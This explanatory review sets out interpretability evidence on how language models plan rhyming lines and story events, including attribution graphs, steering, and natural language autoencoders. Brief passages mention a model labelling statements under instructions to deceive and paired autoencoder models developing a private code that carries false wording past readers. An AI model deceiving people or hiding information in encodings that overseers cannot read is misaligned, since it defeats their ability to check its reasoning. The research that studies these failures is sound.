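# What mechanistic evidence shows about how language models plan rhymes and stories

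## What it means for a language model to plan a line or a story

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. People use chatbots built on these models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to write poems and stories. A rhyming line has to end on a particular sound and a plot usually has to lead somewhere, so a human writer often knows the ending before writing the middle. A language model's basic training, however, scores it only on its guess at the next token, which makes it a puzzle how the model writes verse and fiction.

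Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations in neural networks, investigate whether anything inside the network represents the ending before the model reaches it. They have run experiments on rhyme and, more recently, on stories. The results also bear on why models tend to fall back on the same rhymes, names and plots. A common explanation is that their writing is purely statistical. This explanation rests on assumptions about what happens inside the model, some of which can be tested.

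### How a model writes a couplet

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To produce that line, the model first splits the prompt into tokens, including one for the line break (the newline), and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "it" can come to hold something about "grab" and "carrot". A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer,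 and Improve*, set out in their survey of the field:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next, given all the tokens so far. The model picks one, perhaps "His", adds it to the text and repeats the process to get "hunger".

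Attention passes information only from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The hidden state at the newline therefore contains nothing copied from the second line, which does not exist yet, but every later position can use that state. If the network computes something about "rabbit" at the newline, seven words early, the positions at "like" and "starving" can use it.

### Two ways to reach "rabbit"

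Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, distinguishes two mechanisms by when the model chooses the rhyme. Under improvisation, the model writes "His hunger was like a starving" with no representation of the word to come. Attention brings forward the sound of "grab it" and the subject of the first line only after the model has written those words, and together they make "rabbit" a likely next token. Under planning, the model represents "rabbit" before the line begins and writes the line to lead to it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's researchers expected improvisation, with one path ensuring that the line made sense and another that it rhymed, but found evidence of planning.

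Planning and improvisation can produce the same couplet, word for word, so reading the poem will not show which one the model used. A fluent model that improvises will often find a rhyme. For example, many animals could follow "like a starving" in a line about hunger, and the model can pick one that rhymes.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define planning as having two parts. Forward planning means that an early internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. Backward planning means that the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the later word. In the couplet, forward planning would put "rabbit" at the end of the line, and backward planning would make a comparison such as "like a starving" more likely earlier in the line.

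Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". If a model already represents Austin when it has read only as far as "Texas", and removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, the model is planning forward. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably didn't cause that word. Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as planning.

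In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also distinguish explicit plans, which a model writes out, from implicit ones, which exist only in its hidden states. Anyone can read an explicit plan, such as an outline drafted before a story, but finding an implicit one takes special tools.

### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's hidden states. To look for early signs of a rhyme, they could record the hidden state at the newline in a thousand couplets and label each couplet with its rhyme family, the set of words that share a rhyme sound such as "-ight". They would train the probe on most of the couplets and test it on the rest, without changing the language model. If the probe beats a sensible baseline, the newline state carries information about the rhyme.

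Steering alters a hidden state to see how the output changes. In one method, Maar and colleagues average the newline states of many first lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then add 1.5 times the difference to the newline state of a new "sick" line, which should push the next line towards a "pain" rhyme. A planning site is a position where such a change alters the later rhyme. Successful steering shows that the state at the planning site affects later positions. It is weaker evidence that the model would use the same information in the same way without steering.

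Researchers can also steer with a feature, a direction in the hidden states that is active for one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". Features are hard to find by looking at single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses hidden states as a short list of active features. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the computation of part of the model using a short list of active features, and a cross-layer transcoder writes its results to several layers.

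Activation patching replaces a hidden state with the one from another run of the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the internal states from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one state overwritten by its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that state carried information about the landmark. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so language or sentence type can't explain the change. Copying a state into a run that lacks some behaviour tests whether the state is sufficient to restore that behaviour, while overwriting a state in a run that has the behaviour tests whether the state is necessary.

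Ablation switches off a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to an average, to see what the model loses. It is less precise than patching because it removes everything the component carried. It can also understate a component's importance, because some networks contain backup components that become active when the usual one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

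### Why a readable state may be an unused one

Probes are comparatively easy to run, and their results are easy to over-interpret. A successful probe shows that information is present in a hidden state, but not that the rest of the network uses it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) calls decodability "a property of a reader", where the reader is the researcher's classifier.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network's representations can contain information the network does not use for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the networks' representations with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of that information came from the pretrained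 word vectors used to build the networks.

Later experiments tested the effect of removing the decoded information. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny models on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the last one still open. A probe could estimate nesting depth, but removing the directions it found barely affected the models' performance. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by about 97 percentage points on the harder versions of the task. However, further interventions suggested that attention uses depth and distance to locate the partner.

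The gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses also appears in a full-sized language model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, while the model labelled statements true or false under instructions to deceive. The study ranked features by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Ablating features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

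A hidden state can also contain information about later text even if the model hasn't planned that text. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) contrasts two explanations for such information. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is useless for the next token but useful for a later one. In the breadcrumbs account, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help with later tokens. To test these explanations, the researchers trained models while blocking the training signal from later errors to earlier positions. This reduced performance only slightly in small models on the scale of GPT-2, which favours breadcrumbs. The reduction was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

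Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe circuit sharing as another way a model can develop features that don't help it predict the next token. The model applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at one position also runs at others where it has no immediate use.

In a couplet, the first line already fixes the rhyme sound, so a probe that predicts the second line's rhyme family from the hidden state at the newline may be detecting only the sound of the first line's ending, such as "grab it". Hanna and Ameisen make the general point with a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, though the task requires no planning. For these reasons, studies that intervene on a hidden state provide stronger evidence of planning than studies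 that only decode it.

### What "purely statistical" could mean

A creative default is a rhyme, name, image or plot that a model produces far more often than it needs to when the prompt leaves the choice open. If a user asks for a hundred short stories without describing the characters, and thirty of the heroines are called Elara, that name is a default. Other examples are repeatedly rhyming "light" with "night" whatever the poem is about, or always ending a story with the estranged siblings making up. A default can be identified only across many outputs, because "night" is a perfectly good rhyme in any one poem.

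People who call these habits purely statistical may mean either of two things. One is a claim about process, that a model picks each token without representing what comes later. Rofin and colleagues grant that one could reasonably expect the hidden states of a model trained to predict the next token to hold only what that token requires, and on certain artificial tasks they do. The other is a claim about source, that the model's choices reflect frequencies in its training text and the scoring used in post-training, the later stage in which the model learns from example answers or from scores on its own answers.

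Evidence can bear on one claim without bearing on the other. A model might represent "night" at the newline every time it has written a line ending in "light", then build the next line to end on "night". The claim about process, that the model improvises, would be false, but the claim about source could still be true, because the model may plan "night" because it so often follows "light" in the training text. Another model might improvise every line yet end on varied, unusual words. It would fit the claim about process but show no sign of a default.

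The two claims also call for different experiments. Steering, patching and ablation can test whether an early representation controls a later word. To test the claim about source, researchers need to count what models write and compare the counts with the training text, or compare a model before and after post-training. The claim about source is close to trivial if it means only that everything a model has learned comes from its training. It becomes testable when it predicts which rhyme or name will be most common, and by how much.

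### Why rhyme is the usual test case

Rhyme suits these experiments because, as Maar and colleagues point out, the nature and position of the rhyme word are predictable, but the words just before it don't determine it. If the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it", a researcher knows where the next rhyme should fall and how it should sound before the model writes the second line. The researcher can inspect the model's activations at the newline, list the candidate words, and score thousands of finished lines with a pronouncing dictionary. Jacopin calls rhyming poetry the "cleanest published test case" for whether language models plan ahead.

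Stories have no such target. If a story is to end in a betrayal, the betrayal has no fixed position and requires no particular word; it might take the form of a letter or a locked door. Researchers first have to decide what counts as an event and then how to compare events across different plots. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) labels each event by where something changes (within a character, between characters or in the story's world) and measures distance in events instead of tokens. These labels allow comparison but lose detail, since a wedding and a betrayal both count as changes between characters.

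In fiction, the preceding text is also a stronger rival explanation for apparent planning. A storm warning at the start of a story makes a storm likely to any reader, so a probe on hidden states has to be compared with a predictor that sees only the words so far. Backward planning is even harder to show, because the middle of a story is usually compatible with several endings. A researcher would have to show that the ending the model later wrote had already shaped the middle.

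## Tracing the rhyme circuit in Claude

Most later work on rhyme planning responds to one set of experiments on the carrot couplet. Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from the point where Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "rabbit" to find out where the word came from. They used an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raised or lowered which others on the way to one output token. In May 2026 another team at Anthropic returned to the couplet in a newer model, using a method that turns the hidden state at the newline into English text. The two methods work differently and can go wrong in different ways, which affects how much each can show about the origin of "rabbit".

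### How researchers build an attribution graph

Single neurons are hard to interpret, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their diagrams from a more readable substitute. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the output of Haiku's feed-forward networks. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer. If its input passes a threshold, the feature becomes active and contributes to the imitated output at that layer and every later one:

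imitated output at a layer = sum, over features active at that layer or earlier, of (activation × the direction the feature writes to that layer)

The training objective penalised both differences from the real output and having many features active at once. As a result, an average of only 235 features were active at each token. This sparsity somewhat reduced the transcoder's accuracy. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, where zero would mean a perfect copy.

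For each prompt they studied, the researchers then made two corrections. They added error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder missed at each position. They also held the attention patterns, the weights that set how much each position draws on each earlier one, at the values they had when Haiku read the prompt. With both corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, but it could still reach that output through different internal steps.

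Fixing the attention patterns also makes the influences between features add up in a simple way. The strength of an arrow in the graph is

arrow strength = activation of the first feature × connection weight from the first feature to the second

and the total input to a feature is the sum of the arrows pointing to it. Suppose a "rabbit" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes writing "rabbit" next. Its arrow contributes +2. If another feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of −0.25, its arrow contributes −1, which leaves a total of +1.

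Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program estimates how much each node influenced the output, directly and indirectly, and discards the least influential nodes. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and they group features that do the same job. In a graph of how a model completed a made-up acronym, for example, they merged three features for the word "Digital" because only the initial D mattered. No automatic method grouped features well enough, so the researchers relied on their own judgement.

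The finished graph describes the substitute model, so it is a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues test it by changing features in Haiku itself. For example, Haiku normally completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but when they replaced its "Texas" features with "California" features, it answered "Sacramento". To suppress a feature, they set its activation to a negative multiple of its original value, because setting it to zero often changes the output too little.

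Some of these tests are almost bound to succeed, because when the attention patterns are fixed, changing a feature nearly always has the predicted effect on the features it feeds directly. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what Haiku writes. They also labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of their interventions, which made it harder to fit the labels to the results.

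### The path from "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku write the second line by taking the most likely token at each step, then computed the graph for the line's last word. Important parts of the path to that word ran through the newline before the second line. If Haiku had been improvising, sound and meaning should have been combined only at "starving", the last position before the rhyme.

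The path begins at "it", the last word of the first line. Features there activate features for the rhyme sound, which the researchers labelled "eet/it/et". At the newline, these activate features for specific words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". Six words later, at "starving", the word features feed into features that promote writing "rabbit" next. The full graph also contains features for words with an "ab" sound, as in "grab".

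Besides the rhyme word kept on the newline, Lindsey and colleagues found other cases in which Haiku stored information on line breaks and punctuation. For example, features for harmful requests were often active on the newlines after a user's message. Earlier research on other models had found that attention components involved in judging sentiment often relied on information stored at commas.

Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline, though it wrote only one of them. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was considering alternatives and not simply predicting its own output. This is weak evidence on its own, because a prediction can also include several candidates. The interventions provide a stronger test.

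### Steering the second line

The researchers first intervened at the newline, suppressing the features for the planned words or the rhyme sound and injecting different ones. This strongly changed the probabilities for the last word of the line.

They then repeated an intervention at each position in the couplet, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting a "green" feature that they had found in a different poem. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere might be expected to do little. But the injected "green" feature could have had an effect at any position. If it simply made "green" the most likely next word, injecting it at "starving", just before the rhyme, should have worked best. It worked only at the newline, which suggests that the feature specifies how the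 coming line should end.

These results support forward planning. To look for backward planning, the researchers computed a second graph for the word "like", which comes three words before "rabbit". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features at the newline fed into a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku replaced "like" with a continuation that suited "habit".

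Finally, the researchers let Haiku rewrite the whole line, taking 500 samples for each intervention. With "rabbit" suppressed, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", dropping the comparison several words before the rhyme. A model that used the newline state only to choose its last word might have kept the opening and produced something like "a starving habit". Backward planning should produce the earlier change that Haiku made, though the graph for "like" covers only one word in one poem.

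To test whether the effect extended beyond the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems and injected either "rabbit" or "green" before the second line. Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Without an injection, Haiku continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

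In these examples, Haiku built a grammatical and fairly sensible line around a word unrelated to the poem. One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

However, neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light". The 25 poems show that a change at the newline can determine how a line ends, even when the new ending doesn't rhyme, but they don't show that Haiku normally chooses its rhymes there. The evidence for that comes from the carrot couplet, where the researchers suppressed features that Haiku had activated on its own.

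### How far the Haiku result reaches

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or Haiku may plan some lines and improvise others. The graphs can't distinguish these explanations, because no feature for a planned word would appear in either case. The experiments therefore don't measure how often Haiku plans its rhymes.

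Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their paper presents those successes. They describe these cases as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. One good example is enough to refute the claim that language models never represent a word before they reach it, but not to establish how a model usually writes verse.

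Jacopin also points out that the position-by-position test used a single poem and that the paper gives no numerical steering strength. The strength matters because strong enough steering could put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc". When they inject a feature that was not already active, they often use activations well above its usual range. They suspect they need such high activations because the features capture only part of the mechanism. They may be right, but without the numbers other researchers can't tell how far the couplet experiments departed from Haiku's normal operation.

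The graph is also limited because it treats attention patterns as fixed. It shows that information about "rabbit" passed from the newline to "starving", but not why the model attended to the newline at that point. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph correctly traces the next word, "Sally", to its earlier appearance, but doesn't show how the model located the word that had followed "Aunt" before. A similar mechanism must bring the planned word forward in the couplet when the rhyme is due.

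Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary, so outside researchers have had to look for the effect in open models. Jacopin could not reproduce it in four small models, but Hanna and Ameisen steered rhymes in others, as did Maar and colleagues.

### Turning the newline state into English

A transcoder can reveal a plan only if one of its features represents that plan. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed list of features with ordinary language in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They applied this method to the carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6, a later and more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

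A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state where it would normally receive a word's vector. Given a fixed prompt, it describes the state in four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, uses only that description to produce an estimate of the original hidden state. If the estimate is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information in the hidden state.

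The researchers trained the pair in two stages. In the first, they created example descriptions by giving Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asking it to list the features a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce these lists from the hidden state at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild the hidden state from the list. In the second stage, which used no examples, the verbaliser received a higher reward the closer the rebuilt state was to the original, while training adjusted the reconstructor's weights to reduce the same error.

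The second stage does not require the text to be readable. In early experiments without the first stage, some verbalisers produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from the style it had learned at the start.

They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt states ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean state)

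A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average hidden state, and a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The first stage typically brought the score to 0.3 to 0.4. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The Opus verbaliser wrote five passages at the newline of the couplet, and all five mentioned a rabbit. One passage gave "He was a hungry rabbit" as a possible next line. The text also included "habit" as a possible ending. Lindsey and colleagues had found the same two candidates in Haiku. The verbaliser could not have copied "rabbit" from the second line, because that line comes after the newline.

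The rest of the text was less reliable. It compared the couplet to a limerick and quoted lines that were not in the prompt. Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives one of these lines, "Wearing my white jacket", as an example of an invented detail.

### Why the text can be wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such inventions by running the Opus verbaliser on ordinary text and having another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check the verbaliser's claims against the source. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about specific details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read the verbaliser's descriptions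 for their themes and look for independent evidence before relying on them.

The training does little to discourage false details in the descriptions. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model. Changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, even though the complete descriptions allowed good reconstructions. The true figure is probably higher, because the test misses some claims that matter. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it, so reconstruction quality seems to depend mainly on the gist.

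A reconstructor can also come to rely on a false claim. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial texts whose contents were known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed a private code, in which false wording from the verbaliser helped the reconstructor rebuild the state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders, because paraphrasing the text, reordering it or translating it into French caused only small losses. But these checks could miss a code based on a false claim, since a good paraphrase or translation would preserve the claim.

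The studies also disagree about whether more training makes the problem worse. In the Claude autoencoders, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased with training in the open model families Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting what the model would do. Both results mean that a better reconstruction score does not make an individual sentence more trustworthy.

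Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem is the scoring itself. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify a hidden state, but not that it correctly describes what the state does. Similarly, a reader can find a novel by its library shelf mark without learning anything about the plot.

An earlier result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar autoencoder, fits this argument. The autoencoder's descriptions were enough to pick out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, and that simple probes classified the same states better.

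For the couplet, the main worry is that the verbaliser may have inferred the rhyme instead of reading it from the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could make such inferences. It is a capable language model, and it was first trained to describe what text was likely to come next. If the newline state recorded only a carrot, the sound of "grab it" and the fact that the text was a couplet, the verbaliser might still have produced "rabbit". Checking the description against the first line can't rule this out, because "rabbit" does not appear there.

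### Swapping the rabbit for a mouse

To test whether the description matched anything that Opus used, the researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two hidden states. Subtracting the original state from the edited one gave a direction that should mainly represent the edit, since most of what the descriptions shared, including the white jacket, should cancel out.

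They then added this direction to Opus's real hidden state at the newline:

new state = old state + α × (length of old state) × (difference ÷ length of difference)

The number α sets the length of the added vector relative to the hidden state. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the hidden state, which is a substantial change.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often, and one completion read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Even then, fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word, partly because some of the text became incoherent. One line ended with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers put the overall success rate at roughly 50%.

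The new endings rhyme with each other but not with "grab it", so the edit overrode the rhyme, as injecting "green" had done in Haiku. The researchers conclude that the edit did not give Opus a fully coherent alternative plan. Suppressing "rabbit" in Haiku had a more coherent result, perhaps because "habit" was already active as a second candidate and fitted the rhyme.

The steering might also have worked simply by making "mouse" more likely in whatever Opus wrote next, since the edited description contained that word many times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility. They steered only at the newline, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding the same direction elsewhere would have worked equally well. The position-by-position test had checked this in Haiku.

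The researchers offer a second experiment as a partial answer. A user asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. They took the verbaliser's description of the hidden state at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". Steering with the difference made Opus give odd numbers more often, and it worked better than steering with a random vector. The edit did not name any number, so it could not have worked just by promoting a word in the text.

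Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows the hidden state affects the choice, but they question what it shows about the state itself. The added direction supplies new information, so Opus may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The result would be the same whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer. The same objection applies to the couplet, where steering Opus towards a mouse shows that the newline state can influence the ending but is weaker evidence that Opus had planned a rabbit.

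A more direct test gave different results in the two models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole newline state with the one rebuilt from the "mouse" description, instead of adding a direction to it. In Opus, the replacement did not change the behaviour. The autoencoder reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and the researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer. The plan may also be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may have lost part of it.

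With an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning, the same replacement consistently made Claude 3.5 Haiku write "mouse". Two quite different methods can therefore redirect Haiku's rhyme by making a change at the same place. The evidence that Opus planned "rabbit" still depends on the verbaliser's description and on steering that worked about half the time.

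## Feature-level tests of rhyme planning in open models

Anyone can study the hidden states of an open model, and researchers have released trained transcoders for several of these models. Three studies have used features from such tools to look for the kind of planning that Anthropic reported in Haiku, and found less of it. The larger models they tested carry the rhyme sound from the first line into the second, but seldom build the second line towards a particular word. In the smallest models, steering at the newline doesn't change the rhyme at all.

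### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen first tested planning over a span much shorter than a line of verse. They studied Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models, in five sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded the next token. The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model needs some information about the noun before it can produce the right article. The 458 descriptions covered professions and everyday objects, and 105 of them called for "an".

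A model can score well on this task by always writing "a", which is more common than "an" both in the dataset and in English. The two smallest models did this. The 4B and 8B models wrote "an" in some of the cases that required it, and only the 14B model did so in more than 80% of them.

When given the correct article, even the smallest models usually produced the expected noun. In a similar test with "is" and "are", small models subtracted correctly but didn't use the result to choose the verb one word earlier, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

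Hanna and Ameisen computed attribution graphs to see how the 14B model chose the right article. Their transcoders were simpler than Anthropic's, since each one imitated a single feed-forward network and wrote only to that network's layer. In the accountant example, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is". These fed into features that promote "accountant" or its opening letters, which in turn activated features that promote "an".

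The researchers then searched for such planning features automatically. A feature qualified if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the expected noun directly or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

To test whether the models used these planning features, the researchers set them to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing the features made the models worse at writing "an", and boosting them made the models much better at it, even at 4B and 8B. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a". As a control, the researchers repeated both interventions on random active features. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, but boosting them never helped.

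About as many planning features were active before "a" as before "an", so the difference lies in how the model used them. Because "a" is the default, the model will write it whether or not it has represented "therapist". The representation affects the output only when the model needs the less frequent "an". Before "a", information about the planned word is therefore readable but largely unused, although the model uses the same kind of information elsewhere.

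One simpler explanation for the "an" result is that the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly, with no intermediate step. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. Ablation then did less damage, and boosting hurt as often as it helped, so the intermediate features that promote "an" seem to matter. Another explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the interventions gave similar results.

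The ability did not extend evenly to other languages. In Spanish, where the choice between "el" and "la" depends on the noun that follows, no model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. Few planning features were detected in Spanish, and changing them had little effect. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping in planning features from another sentence produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases, though the test used only ten sentences.

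Post-training did not create the ability either. Before post-training, the models were slightly better at "an" than they were afterwards, but much worse at "is", perhaps because the "is" task involves arithmetic, which post-training emphasises.

### How Qwen finds its rhymes

Writing a couplet requires planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had a larger Qwen model write 985 new first lines on 43 topics, which reduced the chance that the tested models would recite couplets from their training text. Each of the five models then wrote a second line for each first line, taking the most likely token at every step. Hanna and Ameisen used a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the last words of the two lines rhymed.

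The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page". For a first line ending in "take root", it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the 8B model wrote "A love that time cannot undo".

The researchers computed graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model. In one couplet, the 14B model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". At "stayed", features for the sound "-ayed" and for the end of a line of verse were active. The model then began the second line with little sign of a planned ending.

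About halfway through the second line, features that usually appear a few tokens before a line break became active. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, which the end-of-line features marked. Attention then carried the "-ayed" features into the second line, where they stayed active until the model wrote "laid" and end-of-line features led it to stop.

Hanna and Ameisen tested several parts of this circuit:

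- Boosting the end-of-line features early in the second line made the model stop too soon. Suppressing them after the rhyme made it run on far past its usual length.
- Suppressing the same features at the end of the first line cut the rhyme rate below 20% in all but the smallest model. The rate had been 100%, because the researchers used only couplets that the model had rhymed.
- Boosting the features that signal an approaching line break brought the rhyme forward by more than two tokens. Sometimes the model kept on rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing these features also cut the rhyme rate below 20% in the larger models.
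- Blocking the link back to the first line in just five attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) reduced rhyming too, though by less.

Together these tests give good evidence that the models look up the rhyme sound when it is needed. Most lines remained fluent, so the interventions had not simply damaged the models' ability to write.

Qwen often represents a rhyme's sound with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant, rather than a single "-ayed" feature. In a joint review of circuit tracing on open models, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar pattern for words that rhyme with "bent", where the models combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with dedicated rhyme features. The researchers can't yet tell whether the models work this way or whether the transcoders have split one feature into several.

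### The rhyme moves, but the line doesn't prepare for it

To change the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen intervened at the end of the first line. They multiplied the activations of its rhyme features by −3 and injected the rhyme features of another couplet at seven times their original strength. In the 8B and 14B models, the second line then ended on the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% with vowel-only rhymes. This effect is large given that the models produce a full rhyme only about 60% of the time without steering.

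Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning because an early representation controls a later word. It is a weaker kind than Anthropic reported in Haiku, where features for the word "rabbit" were active at the newline. The Qwen features represent how "stayed" sounds but don't specify "laid" or any other rhyme word. A model that improvised its rhymes would also have to represent that sound, and changing it would presumably change the rhyme. The steering result is therefore compatible with improvisation as Jacopin defines it.

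Backward planning would be harder to explain that way. Steering changed the words in the middle of the line, and in the 8B and 14B models it changed them more than random resampling did. The test for backward planning was whether the new words led up to the new rhyme.

To find out, the researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had been written to suit that rhyme, the model should have found the rhyme more easily when finishing that line. It did about equally well with either line.

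They also had the model finish the steered lines without steering. It went back to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. With the original lines the figure was close to 100%, but that comparison is skewed because the researchers had used only couplets that the model had already rhymed. The 8B and 14B results leaned slightly toward what backward planning predicts. A line of verse can usually take many endings, so this test could miss a small amount of preparation. It still counts against the strong version of backward planning, in which the model composes the whole line around its last word.

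### Setting up "in the night"

In a few couplets, the 14B model had active features that promoted a specific word, not just words with the right sound. For example, a feature promoting "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen call these "say X" features and suspect that they help set up short phrases.

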